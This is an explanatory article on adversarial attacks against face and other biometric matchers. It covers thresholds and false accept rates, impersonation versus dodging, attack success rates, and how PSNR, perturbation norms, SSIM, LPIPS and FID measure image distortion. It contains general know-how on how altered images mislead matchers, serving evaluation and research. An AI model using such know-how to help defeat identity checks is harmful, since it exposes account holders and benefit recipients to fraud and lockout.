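# Perturbation size and image distortion metrics in adversarial attacks on biometric systems

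## How a biometric matcher decides and how an altered image can mislead it

A biometric system recognises people by a physical trait, such as the face, a fingerprint or the iris, or by a behavioural one, such as a signature or gait. Its matcher is a program that compares two samples and returns a similarity score. If the score is high enough, the system treats the samples as coming from the same person. An adversarial attack alters a sample, usually by changing the pixel values of a digital image, so that the matcher accepts the wrong person or fails to recognise the right one. The changes may be invisible to a human viewer or may visibly damage the image.

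Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, divide face recognition into identification, which searches a collection for the person in a photograph, and verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face performs verification.

### From photograph to score

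Suppose a bank's app asks a customer for a selfie and compares it with the photograph on file. A detector first finds the face in the selfie and locates five landmarks (the two eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth). The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points sit at fixed positions, and cuts out a small square. The square measures 112 by 112 pixels in *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which tested 15 openly available or self-trained matchers, and 160 by 160 in *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023). Kilany and Mahfouz cite a rise in accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% for FaceNet, a widely used matcher, when an alignment step follows detection.

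A neural network turns the square into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. Most current matchers scale every embedding to length 1 and use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as the similarity score *s*. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Some papers instead report the squared distance *d* = 2 − 2*s*, which carries the same information.

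In the last step, the matcher compares the score with a threshold, often written τ, and declares a match if the score is at or above it. The meaning of a score depends on the matcher that produced it. The thresholds that Yang and colleagues list for their 15 matchers, converted from distances to cosines, range from about 0.16 to about 0.46, so a pair of photographs scoring 0.3 would match on only some of them.

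### The threshold and the false accept rate

Operators usually choose a threshold by deciding how often they can tolerate the matcher accepting a stranger. The false accept rate (FAR), which some sources call the false match rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. To find the threshold for a FAR of 1%, one scores every pair in a set of photographs of many different people and picks the value that only the top 1% of scores reach. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) did this with 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. They point out that the sample is still 500 photographs, because pairs that share a photograph are not independent. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) used three million pairs and a score averaged over several matchers, and found thresholds of 0.172 for a FAR of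 1%, 0.247 for 0.1% and 0.316 for 0.01%.

Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more rightful users. Rejecting a rightful user is a false negative, which the US standards agency NIST defines as a failure to associate two photographs of one person. In one-to-one comparison, NIST calls the frequency of this error the false non-match rate.

Good matchers can use strict thresholds and still reject few genuine comparisons. In NIST's ongoing test of fingerprint matchers, with results updated in November 2026, the top five entries reject fewer than 3 in 1,000 genuine single-finger comparisons at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. For faces, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence* that NIST's one-to-one benchmark reports performance at a false match rate of 1 in a million. Much of the attack literature uses far more lenient rates of 1% or 0.1%, and attack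 success rates measured at one setting do not carry over to another.

The stated FAR can also be wrong. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how 13 published methods for hiding faces from recognition were evaluated, and found that ten used the same four threshold values, copied from paper to paper since 2021. Those values suit aligned crops fairly well, but many of the papers gave the matcher a shrunken version of the whole photograph. Whole photographs of different people resemble one another more than aligned crops do because they share framing and background. On such input, the copied thresholds produced an actual FAR of 2.3% to 5.4% instead of the nominal 1%.

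*AdvBiom* is inconsistent about the threshold for the matcher ArcFace at 0.1% FAR, giving it as 0.36 in early figure captions and 0.28 in the experiments. One caption presents a warped face that scores 0.33 against its original as a successful evasion, but the same face would still match at a threshold of 0.28.

### Two goals that pull the score in opposite directions

In an impersonation attack, the attacker wants the matcher to accept an image as a specific other person, so the score against that person's photograph must reach the threshold. In a dodging attack, which some papers call obfuscation or evasion, the attacker wants the matcher not to recognise the person shown, so the score must fall below the threshold. The invented scores below show what happens to each attack when an operator raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40.

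| Comparison | Score before | Score after | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's altered photo with Ben's photo | 0.05 | 0.35 | Match: impersonation succeeds | No match: impersonation fails |
| Ana's altered photo with Ana's other photo | 0.70 | 0.35 | Match: dodging fails | No match: dodging succeeds |

Nothing about the images differs between the last two columns. The stricter threshold defeats the impersonation and completes the dodge.

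Measured results also show that a stricter threshold makes it easier for an altered image to avoid a match. Wei and colleagues ran an added-noise attack called TI-DIM on nearly 100,000 face images and counted how many no longer matched their originals. The share rose from 85.9% at a FAR of 1% to 93.5% at 0.1% and 97.1% at 0.01%. For a weaker attack, Chameleon, it nearly doubled over the same range, from 18.8% to 35.1%. For impersonation, Kim and colleagues tested an earlier attack that reconstructs a face from a matcher's scores, and only about 0.2% of its images passed at a threshold of 1 in a million. Their improved version reached between 33% and 89% on openly available matchers, so a strict threshold makes impersonation harder but doesn't rule it out.

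A threshold that is too low therefore overstates the success of impersonation and understates that of dodging, so papers that report both goals under one faulty threshold have errors in opposite directions. When Parlayıcı and colleagues rescored their reproduction of AMT-GAN, an impersonation method, with a threshold that matched its input, its success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

Impersonation is usually harder than dodging because the altered image's embedding has to land near one particular embedding, while a dodging image can move away from a person's embeddings in almost any direction. Deb and colleagues used the same type of generator for both attacks, and their images dodged ArcFace in 64.5% of comparisons but impersonated a chosen target in only 24.3%, even though they allowed larger changes for impersonation.

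### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. If a pixel's brightness goes from 120 to 124 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the perturbation at that pixel is 4. Random changes of that size barely affect a matcher's score, but an attack chooses the changes together. A neural matcher computes its score through a long series of arithmetic operations, and an attacker can use these operations to calculate whether each pixel should be lighter or darker to move the score in the desired direction. Thousands of tiny changes that each move the score slightly in that direction can add up to a large change.

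Cropping and resizing change the perturbation before the photograph reaches the network. Parlayıcı and colleagues altered photographs with MI-FGSM, a standard gradient-based attack, and scored the same files in two ways. When the whole photograph was shrunk to the network's input size, 54.8% of the images evaded recognition. When the photographs were instead put through face detection, alignment and cropping, as in deployed systems, 24.4% did. A step-by-step breakdown on a smaller sample traced most of the loss to resampling, which lowered the success rate by 26.6 percentage points, while discarding the edges lowered it by 4.7. The visible damage to the photographs was identical in both cases, so the same distortion figure can correspond to very different success rates.

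The calculation described above requires access to the matcher's internals. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has that access to the matcher under test, and black-box when the attacker lacks it. In some black-box attacks, the attacker sends images to the matcher and learns from the scores or yes-or-no answers it returns. In others, the attacker prepares the altered image on a substitute matcher, without using the target, and hopes the image will transfer, meaning that it will also mislead the target. Transfer works to the extent that different matchers rely on similar features of the face. Deb and colleagues use the term semi-white-box for a middle case, in which an attacker trains an image generator against one available matcher and then runs the generator without that matcher.

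An attack's success against a matcher it has full access to (white-box success) is a poor predictor of its success against other matchers (transfer). In 2023 tests by Deb and colleagues, projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the pixels over many small steps, had full access to FaceNet and dodged it in 99.7% of comparisons. The same attack dodged ArcFace in 33.3% and one commercial matcher in 1.5%. Their own generator, trained on FaceNet, had nearly the same success rate against FaceNet as PGD but dodged the same commercial matcher in 60.7% of comparisons.

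Parlayıcı and colleagues later found that part of the apparent transfer in whole-photograph tests arises because the substitute and target models shrink the image onto the same pixel grid. Transfer figures from these tests can therefore overstate how far the models share weaknesses in face recognition.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that put the score on the side of the threshold the attacker wants. Deb and colleagues write it separately for the two goals:

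ASR for dodging = (number of comparisons with score < τ) ÷ (total number of comparisons)

ASR for impersonation = (number of comparisons with score ≥ τ) ÷ (total number of comparisons)

Yang and colleagues use one expression for both dodging and impersonation. They label each pair of photographs 1 if it shows one person and 0 if it shows two, then count the altered pairs for which the matcher's decision differs from the label. A wrong decision is a successful dodge if the pair shows one person and a successful impersonation if it shows two.

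An attacker who alters nothing sometimes succeeds too, and that success rate is the baseline for any ASR. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) puts it at no more than roughly the number of tries multiplied by the false match rate. For thirty tries at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, that limit is about 3%. An impersonation ASR of 3% would therefore be unimpressive under those conditions, but it would be far above the baseline for a single try at a false match rate of 1 in a million.

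In a dodging test, some comparisons may fail even without an alteration, and this baseline failure rate depends on the photograph used for comparison. If the evaluator compares the altered image with another photograph of the same person, the baseline is the matcher's ordinary false non-match rate. If the evaluator uses the unaltered original, as Wei and colleagues do, the baseline is zero, because an image always matches itself. The measured success rate also depends on how failed detections are counted. Parlayıcı and colleagues count an image in which the detector finds no face as a successful dodge, reasoning that a system cannot match a face it cannot find.

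The attack success rate (ASR) can depend as much on the matcher as on the attack. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes an impersonation method that covers part of the image with a computed patch. The method reached an ASR of 54% against a matcher built on the ResNet50 network and 27% against FaceNet.

### Why the change should be small

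An adversarial attack differs from substitution or vandalism in that the altered image still passes for an ordinary picture of the person it started from, which attackers have practical reasons to want. If appearance didn't matter, the attacker's task would be easy. Ana could submit a photograph of Ben to impersonate him, or a grey rectangle to dodge.

A person may look at the altered image. Deb and colleagues object to attacks with printed eyeglass frames, stickers and projected light because a human operator would notice them, and they say a digitally altered image should likewise look like a legitimate photograph of the attacker. The altered image may also be the one on file. Deb and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with enrolled photographs so that citizens no longer match their own records and lose access to benefits or health care. Their example is India's Aadhaar identity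 programme, whose gallery they put at about 1.35 billion faces. A stored photograph can be audited long after the attack, and visible damage can raise suspicion.

The third reason concerns privacy rather than fraud. Much recent work on dodging comes from researchers who build privacy tools for people who post photographs online but do not want face-recognition companies to index them. These users want their friends to see a normal picture. Wei and colleagues add that a photograph with the identity removed is often still used for other purposes, such as estimating age, expression or gaze direction with software, and they score methods on how well they preserve those estimates.

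Misleading a matcher with a small change is hard. Among the twelve methods that Wei and colleagues compared, Adv-Makeup produced faces that look identical to the originals, but none of them escaped recognition at any of the three thresholds. Every attack should therefore be judged by how much distortion it needs to reach a given level of success. This requires a measure of the change, such as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared pixel change in decibels. The result also depends on how the attacker limits the change. A budget sets a hard upper limit, while a distance penalty makes each further change count against the attack without forbidding it.

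## What PSNR measures and how it relates to a perturbation budget

An 8-bit colour photograph stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels therefore has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, and its perturbation is a list of changes, one for each value. PSNR and the norms that attackers use to set a budget each reduce this list to a single number. Because these numbers all come from the same list, a reader can often convert one into another and check whether a paper's reported values are consistent.

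### From pixel changes to decibels

The calculation begins with the mean squared error (MSE). With δ for the change at one pixel value and n for the number of values,

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ÷ n

Squaring keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. It also gives large changes extra weight, so that one change of 10 adds as much as a hundred changes of 1. The square root of the MSE is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is back on the 0-to-255 scale and gives the typical size of a change. PSNR compares the RMSE with 255, the largest value a pixel can hold:

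PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 ÷ RMSE) = 10 · log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less change. An RMSE of 1 gives 48.1 dB. If the two images are identical, the RMSE is zero and the PSNR is infinite.

PSNR is logarithmic, so equal differences in decibels correspond to equal ratios of RMSE. Halving the RMSE adds 20 · log₁₀(2) = 6.02 dB, whether it falls from 16 to 8 or from 2 to 1. Dividing it by ten adds 20 dB. A PSNR gap that looks modest can therefore reflect a large difference in pixel error. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) lists a PSNR of 33.21 dB for TIP-IM, an attack that adds noise, and 24.54 dB for its own attack, which redraws the face with an image generator. The corresponding RMSEs are about 5.6 and 15.1, so the typical pixel change is about 2.7 times as large in the redrawn faces.

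Ordinary image compression gives a sense of scale for PSNR. *On the Computation of PSNR for a Set of Images or Video* (Keleş, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a standard set of photographs compressed with the BPG image format. The average PSNR ranged from 36.2 dB at the lightest of four compression settings to 27.1 dB at the heaviest. An attack with an RMSE of 4 has a PSNR of 36.1 dB, close to the lightest setting, and one with an RMSE of 8 has a PSNR of 30.1 dB, near the middle of the range.

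### Converting a budget into PSNR

A budget limits a norm, which is a measure of the overall size of the perturbation. Attack papers use three:

- The L0 norm is the number of pixel values that changed, by however much.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change.

An L∞ budget sets a floor under the PSNR. If no value changes by more than ε, no squared change exceeds ε², and neither does their average. The RMSE is then at most ε, and

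PSNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(255 ÷ ε)

The PSNR floor is 36.1 dB for ε = 4, 30.1 dB for ε = 8 and 24.0 dB for ε = 16. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, changes nearly every pixel value by +ε or −ε, so the PSNR of its images is almost exactly at the floor. Attacks that take many small steps change some values by less than ε, so their PSNR is higher. If the changes were spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the RMSE would be ε ÷ √3 and the PSNR would be 4.8 dB above the floor. A reported PSNR below the floor points to a mistake, either because the attack exceeded its budget or because the PSNR calculation used a different pixel scale or original image.

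A PSNR figure alone cannot show that an attack stayed within an L∞ budget. In a 112-by-112 colour crop, turning twelve pixels from black to white gives a PSNR of 30.2 dB, slightly above the minimum that ε = 8 guarantees, although the largest change is 255.

For the L2 norm the conversion is exact, provided that one knows the number of pixel values:

RMSE = L2 ÷ √n

Many papers scale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so the peak in the PSNR formula is 1 instead of 255. On that scale, an L2 norm of 5 in a crop of 112 × 112 × 3 values gives an RMSE of 5 ÷ 194 = 0.0258 and a PSNR of 31.8 dB. In a crop of 160 × 160 × 3 values, the same norm gives 34.9 dB because it is spread over about twice as many values. Converting an L2 budget to PSNR therefore requires the image size.

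| RMSE (0–255 scale) | PSNR | L2 norm, 112 × 112 × 3 (0–1 scale) | L2 norm, 160 × 160 × 3 (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 dB | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 42.1 dB | 1.52 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 3.04 | 4.35 |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 6.09 | 8.69 |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 12.17 | 17.39 |

Yang and colleagues divide the L2 norm by √n to remove its dependence on image size. The result, which they call the normalized L2 distance, is the RMSE, so it converts directly to PSNR. Their black-box tests allowed an L∞ norm of up to 8 or a normalized L2 distance of up to 4, which guarantee a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB and 36.1 dB respectively. These minimums differ by 6 dB, so success rates under the two budgets are not directly comparable.

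Their white-box tests show how much the choice of norm matters. For each pair of photographs, they searched for the smallest perturbation that worked, then took the median. The L2 form of FGSM makes larger changes where they affect the score more, and it needed an RMSE of 1.09 (47.4 dB) to dodge ArcFace. The L∞ form changes every value by the same amount and needed a change of 1.97 per value (about 42.2 dB). The C&W attack, which searches directly for a small L2 norm, needed an RMSE of only 0.79 (50.2 dB). If a paper compares the PSNR of an L2 attack with that of an L∞ attack, part of the difference comes from the norm.

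An L0 budget sets only a loose lower bound on PSNR. If k of n values change, each by at most 255, the PSNR is at least 10 · log₁₀(n ÷ k). For example, if 1% of the values change, the PSNR is at least 20 dB.

All these conversions assume that the norm applies to pixels. *AEGIS* (2025), a method for hiding the identity of 3D face avatars, instead alters coefficients stored in the avatar, which affect pixels only when the avatar is rendered. In one test with an L2 budget of 6, 80% of the faces could still be verified. Putting that 6 into the formula above would give a meaningless PSNR. Computing a valid one requires rendering the avatar before and after the change and comparing the images.

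### Equal PSNR, unequal visibility

Changing every pixel value in a face crop by 8 gives an MSE of 8² = 64. Changing only 1% of the values, each by 80, gives the same MSE, 0.01 × 80² = 64, so both images have a PSNR of 30.1 dB.

| Measure (112 × 112 × 3 crop) | Change of 8 in every value | Change of 80 in 1% of values |
|---|---|---|
| L0 norm | 37,632 | 376 |
| L2 norm (0–1 scale) | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| L∞ norm (0–255 scale) | 8 | 80 |
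| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |

If all the changes of 8 are increases, the photograph becomes slightly brighter, and a viewer without the original probably wouldn't notice. If increases and decreases are mixed at random, the face looks faintly grainy. The 376 changes of 80 could form a pale square of about 11 by 11 pixels on one cheek, which anyone would see, or be scattered across the picture as specks.

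The MSE is the same in all these cases because it depends only on the sizes of the changes. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) lists the consequences. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged, so it carries no information about where the errors are. It also ignores the sign of each error and the content of the image, although noise that disappears in hair can stand out on a smooth forehead. SSIM and other metrics are designed to account for some of these factors.

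Some versions of PSNR deliberately ignore overall changes in brightness or contrast. The video algorithm published by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, first fits the altered picture to the original, which removes these differences. A uniform brightening by 8 would then count as no error, but the pale square would still count. This makes sense for testing a video link, where a brightness offset is a calibration fault, but in an attack study it would hide part of what the attacker did.

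Published results contain similar mismatches between PSNR and visible quality. TIP-IM has the highest PSNR of the six attacks that Ahmadieh and Karimian compare, yet they describe the faces it produces as having ghosting and unnatural skin texture. They are judging a competitor by eye, so this is weak evidence about TIP-IM itself, but the definition of PSNR does allow an image with visible artifacts to score high.

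### Reporting choices that move the number

Two researchers can get different PSNRs from the same pair of files, most simply because of how they handle the pixel range. Software may store pixels on a scale of 0 to 255, 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, and the peak in the formula must equal the width of that range, which is 255, 1 or 2 respectively. With the right peak, the PSNR is the same on every scale. Using a peak of 255 with 0-to-1 pixels makes it 48.1 dB too high, and using a peak of 1 with −1-to-1 pixels makes it 6 dB too low. *Sigma Delta quantization for images* (2020) sets the peak at 1 for grey images and 255 for colour ones, which is harmless as long as the grey pixels run from 0 to 1 and the colour pixels from 0 to 255. The pixel range also matters for norms, because an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.063 on the −1-to-1 scale.

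The treatment of colour can matter even more. Some researchers average the squared error over red, green and blue, while others convert both images to brightness and compare only that. In the most common conversion, blue makes up only 11.4% of brightness, so an attack that changes only blue, by 8 at every pixel, has a PSNR of 34.8 dB over the three colours but 48.9 dB on brightness. Brightness alone is the usual choice for video, as *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* (2009) notes. The image-restoration paper *Back-Projection Pipeline* (2021) follows benchmarks that calculate PSNR differently, so it uses three versions, one over the colours and two on brightness with different conversion code.

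The divisor used to calculate the MSE also needs checking. The formula in *DiffAttack* divides the summed squared error by width times height, with no factor for the number of colour channels. This is correct for a greyscale image, but if the sum runs over three colour channels, the MSE is three times too large and the PSNR is 4.8 dB too low. The formula does not show whether the sum runs over one channel or three.

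**Face crop or whole photograph.** When an attack alters only the face, the background has zero error, so including it lowers the average error. If the altered region fills a fraction f of the photograph, measuring the whole photograph instead of the region adds 10 · log₁₀(1 ÷ f) decibels to the PSNR, which is 6 dB when the face fills a quarter of the picture and 10 dB when it fills a tenth. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) edits an aligned face, blends it back into the original photograph and then reports 28.18 dB. For *DiffAttack*, the same two researchers edited and scored the full image without blending, and reported 24.54 dB. An altered region covering 43% of the photograph would produce that gap even if both attacks changed the pixels they touch equally strongly.

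Resizing creates a related problem, because PSNR can only be calculated for two images of the same size and someone has to choose how to shrink the original. When Parlayıcı and colleagues resized the original in their own files with the interpolation method that the attack code had used, the largest change was 16.00, exactly the nominal budget. With a different method it was 53, mostly because the two methods shrink the image differently. Shrinking can also erase a perturbation. If neighbouring pixels change by +8 and −8 in a checkerboard pattern, averaging them in blocks of four cancels the changes completely. A PSNR measured at the matcher's input size may therefore be a poor measure of distortion in the full-size file that a person would look at.

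If an attack adds 8 to a pixel at 250, the software clips the result to 255, so the actual change is 5. PSNR computed before clipping therefore describes an image with values that an 8-bit file cannot store. The effect is small for most faces but large on blank paper. If an attack adds or subtracts 8 at random on a white background, clipping removes every increase, which halves the MSE and raises the PSNR by 3 dB.

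Saving an 8-bit file also rounds each value to a whole number. This hardly matters for a perturbation with an RMSE of 8. But the smallest successful C&W perturbations that Yang and colleagues found had median RMSEs between 0.39 and 0.85 across their 15 matchers, and rounding perturbations that small can change both the distortion and the outcome of the attack. For example, a change of 0.4 at every value has a PSNR of 56.1 dB before saving, but rounding removes it entirely and leaves a file identical to the original. Researchers should therefore measure the PSNR and the success rate on the same saved file.

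A table could report the average "PSNR" of a set of images in any of three ways, which give different results. Suppose an attack alters one photograph with an RMSE of 2 and another with an RMSE of 16. Their PSNRs are 42.1 and 24.0 dB, which average to 33.1 dB. Averaging the RMSEs first gives 9, which converts to 29.0 dB. Averaging the MSEs first gives 130, which converts to 27.0 dB.

The mean of the PSNRs is never lower than the PSNR of the mean MSE, because the logarithm gives heavily damaged images less influence than a plain average of their errors does. Keleş and colleagues prove this and show that averaging the PSNRs corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the MSEs. The gap depends on how much the error varies between images. It was 0.15 to 0.46 dB for compressed photographs, and 2.07 dB for 100 photographs that a neural network had enlarged, a few of which came out much worse than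 the rest. Keleş and colleagues' formula predicts about 2.5 dB when the errors follow an exponential distribution, but the gap can be larger, and was 3.8 dB for one video clip. The choice of averaging method should therefore matter little for an attack that uses its full L∞ budget on every image, and more for a generator that alters some faces much more than others.

Averaging PSNR also requires a rule for failed attempts. If an attack fails and returns the original photograph, that image has an infinite PSNR, and a single one makes the mean infinite. The researcher must exclude the image, cap its PSNR or average the MSE instead. Excluding failures leaves a mean PSNR that covers only successful attacks, while the success rate covers all attempts.

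### What a paper must state

Papers on learned image compression, which uses neural networks to shrink files and PSNR as its main measure of quality, often leave these choices out. In *LIC-Audit*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that 231 of 306 PSNR curves were released without a stated averaging method. They also re-ran eight public compression programs. None came with a full statement of its measurement rules, and the six whose published figures they could reproduce fitted five different sets of rules.

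Fu and colleagues compared programs by the file size each needed at equal PSNR, and the results changed most when the two programs' PSNRs were averaged differently. Changing the averaging method for both programs shifted the result by a median of 0.53 percentage points, while changing it for only one shifted it by 8.5. An attack paper runs the same risk when it compares its own PSNR with figures copied from earlier papers, which may have used a different averaging method.

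*AudioLift* (2026), which animates a head from a single photograph, fully describes its PSNR calculation in a few lines. It measures 8-bit colour images over all 512 × 512 × 3 values, uses a peak of 255, computes the PSNR of each frame and averages the results in decibels. It also mentions converting the pixels from 8-bit values before subtracting them, because unsigned 8-bit arithmetic has no negative numbers and would turn 120 − 124 into 252.

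An attack paper should also identify the two images it compares, the region and resolution, and the method used to resize the original. It should state whether PSNR was measured on the saved file, after clipping and rounding, and whether the average includes failed attacks. If the attack has a budget, the paper should give the norm, the pixel scale, the number of values and the largest change, which PSNR does not reveal. Keleş and colleagues also recommend publishing the variance with the mean. For a face attack, the description could read: "PSNR between the saved 8-bit attack image and the original aligned crop, over 112 × 112 × 3 values with peak 255, computed per image and averaged in decibels over all 1,000 attempts, none of which returned an unaltered image; L∞ budget 8 on the 0–255 scale; standard deviation and largest change given alongside."

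## Other distortion metrics and how well they match what people see

PSNR, which is computed from mean squared error, can give the same value to a slight overall brightening and to a pale square on one cheek. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) wrote that squared error performs poorly as a visual metric and urged engineers to look for alternatives. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks in computer vision, lists three alternatives alongside PSNR as measures of imperceptibility. SSIM compares local patterns in two images, LPIPS compares the features a neural network computes from them, and FID compares two sets of images.

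### SSIM

SSIM (structural similarity) compares two images one small window at a time. Common choices are a block of 8 by 8 pixels and an area of 11 by 11 in which the centre counts most. For each window, the software computes the mean brightness of the original and of the altered image (μx and μy), their standard deviations (σx and σy), which measure contrast, and their covariance (σxy), which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. Three ratios then compare the windows:

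brightness = (2·μx·μy + C₁) ÷ (μx² + μy² + C₁)

contrast = (2·σx·σy + C₂) ÷ (σx² + σy² + C₂)

structure = (σxy + C₃) ÷ (σx·σy + C₃)

The constants stop the ratios from becoming unstable when a window is very dark or flat. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives their usual values for 8-bit images: C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5, and C₃ is half of C₂. The SSIM of the window is the product of the three ratios, which simplifies to

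SSIM = [(2·μx·μy + C₁) · (2·σxy + C₂)] ÷ [(μx² + μy² + C₁) · (σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The score for the whole image is the average over all window positions. Identical images score 1, and a window with light and dark swapped can score below 0.

Suppose an attack randomly adds 8 to each pixel value or subtracts 8 from it. On a smooth forehead, where the standard deviation might be 5, the noise raises the variance from 25 to about 89 while the covariance stays near 25. The window's SSIM falls to (50 + 58.5) ÷ (25 + 89 + 58.5) = 0.63. In hair with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise leaves an SSIM of 0.98. PSNR is 30.1 dB in both places. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that people see perturbations more easily on flat areas than on textured ones, which matches the SSIM values here.

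Averaging SSIM over the image hides local damage. In a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, a pale square of 11 by 11 touches about 4% of the 11-by-11 windows. Even if all of those windows scored 0.5, the image would score about 0.98, given a score of 1 in the other windows. Many programs also compute SSIM on brightness alone, so they miss changes in hue that leave brightness the same.

As with PSNR, the 255 in SSIM's constants has to become 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the constants dominate the formula and almost any pair of images scores close to 1. The window size also affects the score, so a paper should state it.

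### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using a neural network trained to classify ordinary photographs. It runs both images through the network and records the output of several layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger shapes. At each position in a layer, LPIPS scales the two output vectors to the same length, subtracts one from the other, weights the differences and sums their squares. It averages these sums over all positions in each layer, then adds the layer averages together. Identical images have a distance of 0. There is no fixed maximum, and values from different networks are not comparable.

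The weights connect LPIPS to human vision. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) describes them as a linear weighting learned to correlate well with human perception. The training data come from two-alternative forced choices, in which people look at a reference patch and two distorted versions and pick the version closer to the reference.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, scored metrics against five human judgments per case of which of two distorted versions looked closer to the original. If four of the five people choose the same version, a metric that ranks that version closer scores 80%. A person who chooses it with a probability of 0.8 would score only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average, so a metric can score higher than an individual human.

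The human judgments behind LPIPS record which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original. They don't show whether anyone would notice the distortion, and no LPIPS value marks the threshold of visibility. The underlying network was also trained to classify objects, not to tell people apart. A subtle change to the shape of someone's eyes may therefore raise LPIPS less than light grain across the skin, even though the change to the eyes matters more to anyone who knows the person.

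*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both metrics for images attacked under three L∞ budgets.

| L∞ budget (0–255 scale) | Minimum PSNR | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 18.0 dB | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The minimum PSNR is calculated from the budget, while the values in the other two columns are measured. At a budget of 8, the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, nearly as large as the mean, so the same budget distorted some pictures far more than others. *RAID* doesn't call even its smallest perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is low. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) makes the same distinction for LPIPS and for DISTS, a related metric that also compares texture.

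### FID

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two collections of images. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, usually 2,048 numbers. The software then computes the mean μ of each collection's features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr stands for the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first part of the formula measures the difference in the features' averages, and the second measures the difference in their spread. A low FID means the two collections have similar statistics.

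The FID formula does not pair each altered image with its original. If an attack on 1,000 face photographs returned, for each person, the untouched photograph of the next person in the list, the input and output collections would contain exactly the same pictures. The FID would be 0, even though every output showed the wrong face. One ruined photograph among a thousand good ones would also barely change the FID. Small collections make the FID harder to estimate, because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

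*Beyond Vulnerabilities* equates a lower FID with greater perceptual similarity, but this can hold only for the collections of images as wholes. If an attack redraws faces with an image generator, FID can measure how closely its output as a group resembles real photographs. Showing that each photograph stayed close to its original requires a metric that compares pairs, such as PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

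### A brighter picture and a shifted one

The metrics differ most clearly on changes that people hardly notice. One example is a grey image of vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, with values alternating between 80 and 160. Raising every value by 8 leaves the contrast and structure ratios of SSIM at exactly 1 and lowers the brightness ratio to 0.998. Moving the pattern one pixel sideways changes half of the values by 80. The covariance between the old and new stripes is then zero, so SSIM falls close to zero.

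| Change to the stripes | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by 8 | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |
| 8 added or subtracted at random | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.98 |
| Pattern moved by one pixel | 80 | 13.1 dB | 0.02 |

A person who saw the shifted stripes a minute after the original would probably call them the same picture. The shift scores by far the worst on both metrics because each metric compares a location only with the same location in the other image. Stripes this fine are an extreme case. A one-pixel shift changes little in smooth skin but can change a lot in hair or fabric. Brightening also affects SSIM. In a dark window with a mean of 20, adding 8 lowers the brightness ratio to 0.95.

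LPIPS in principle tolerates small movements better, since the later layers of a network summarise larger areas, but they still affect it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a study of attacks on models that answer questions about pictures, compared its attack with harmless edits. Cropping a photograph by two pixels and resizing it gave an LPIPS of 0.074. The attack, with an L∞ budget of 8, gave 0.067 and also lowered SSIM less, to 0.892. Saving the photograph as a nearly lossless JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006. On both metrics, the crop was a larger change than the attack, which the study reports was perceptible in a minority of images on close inspection.

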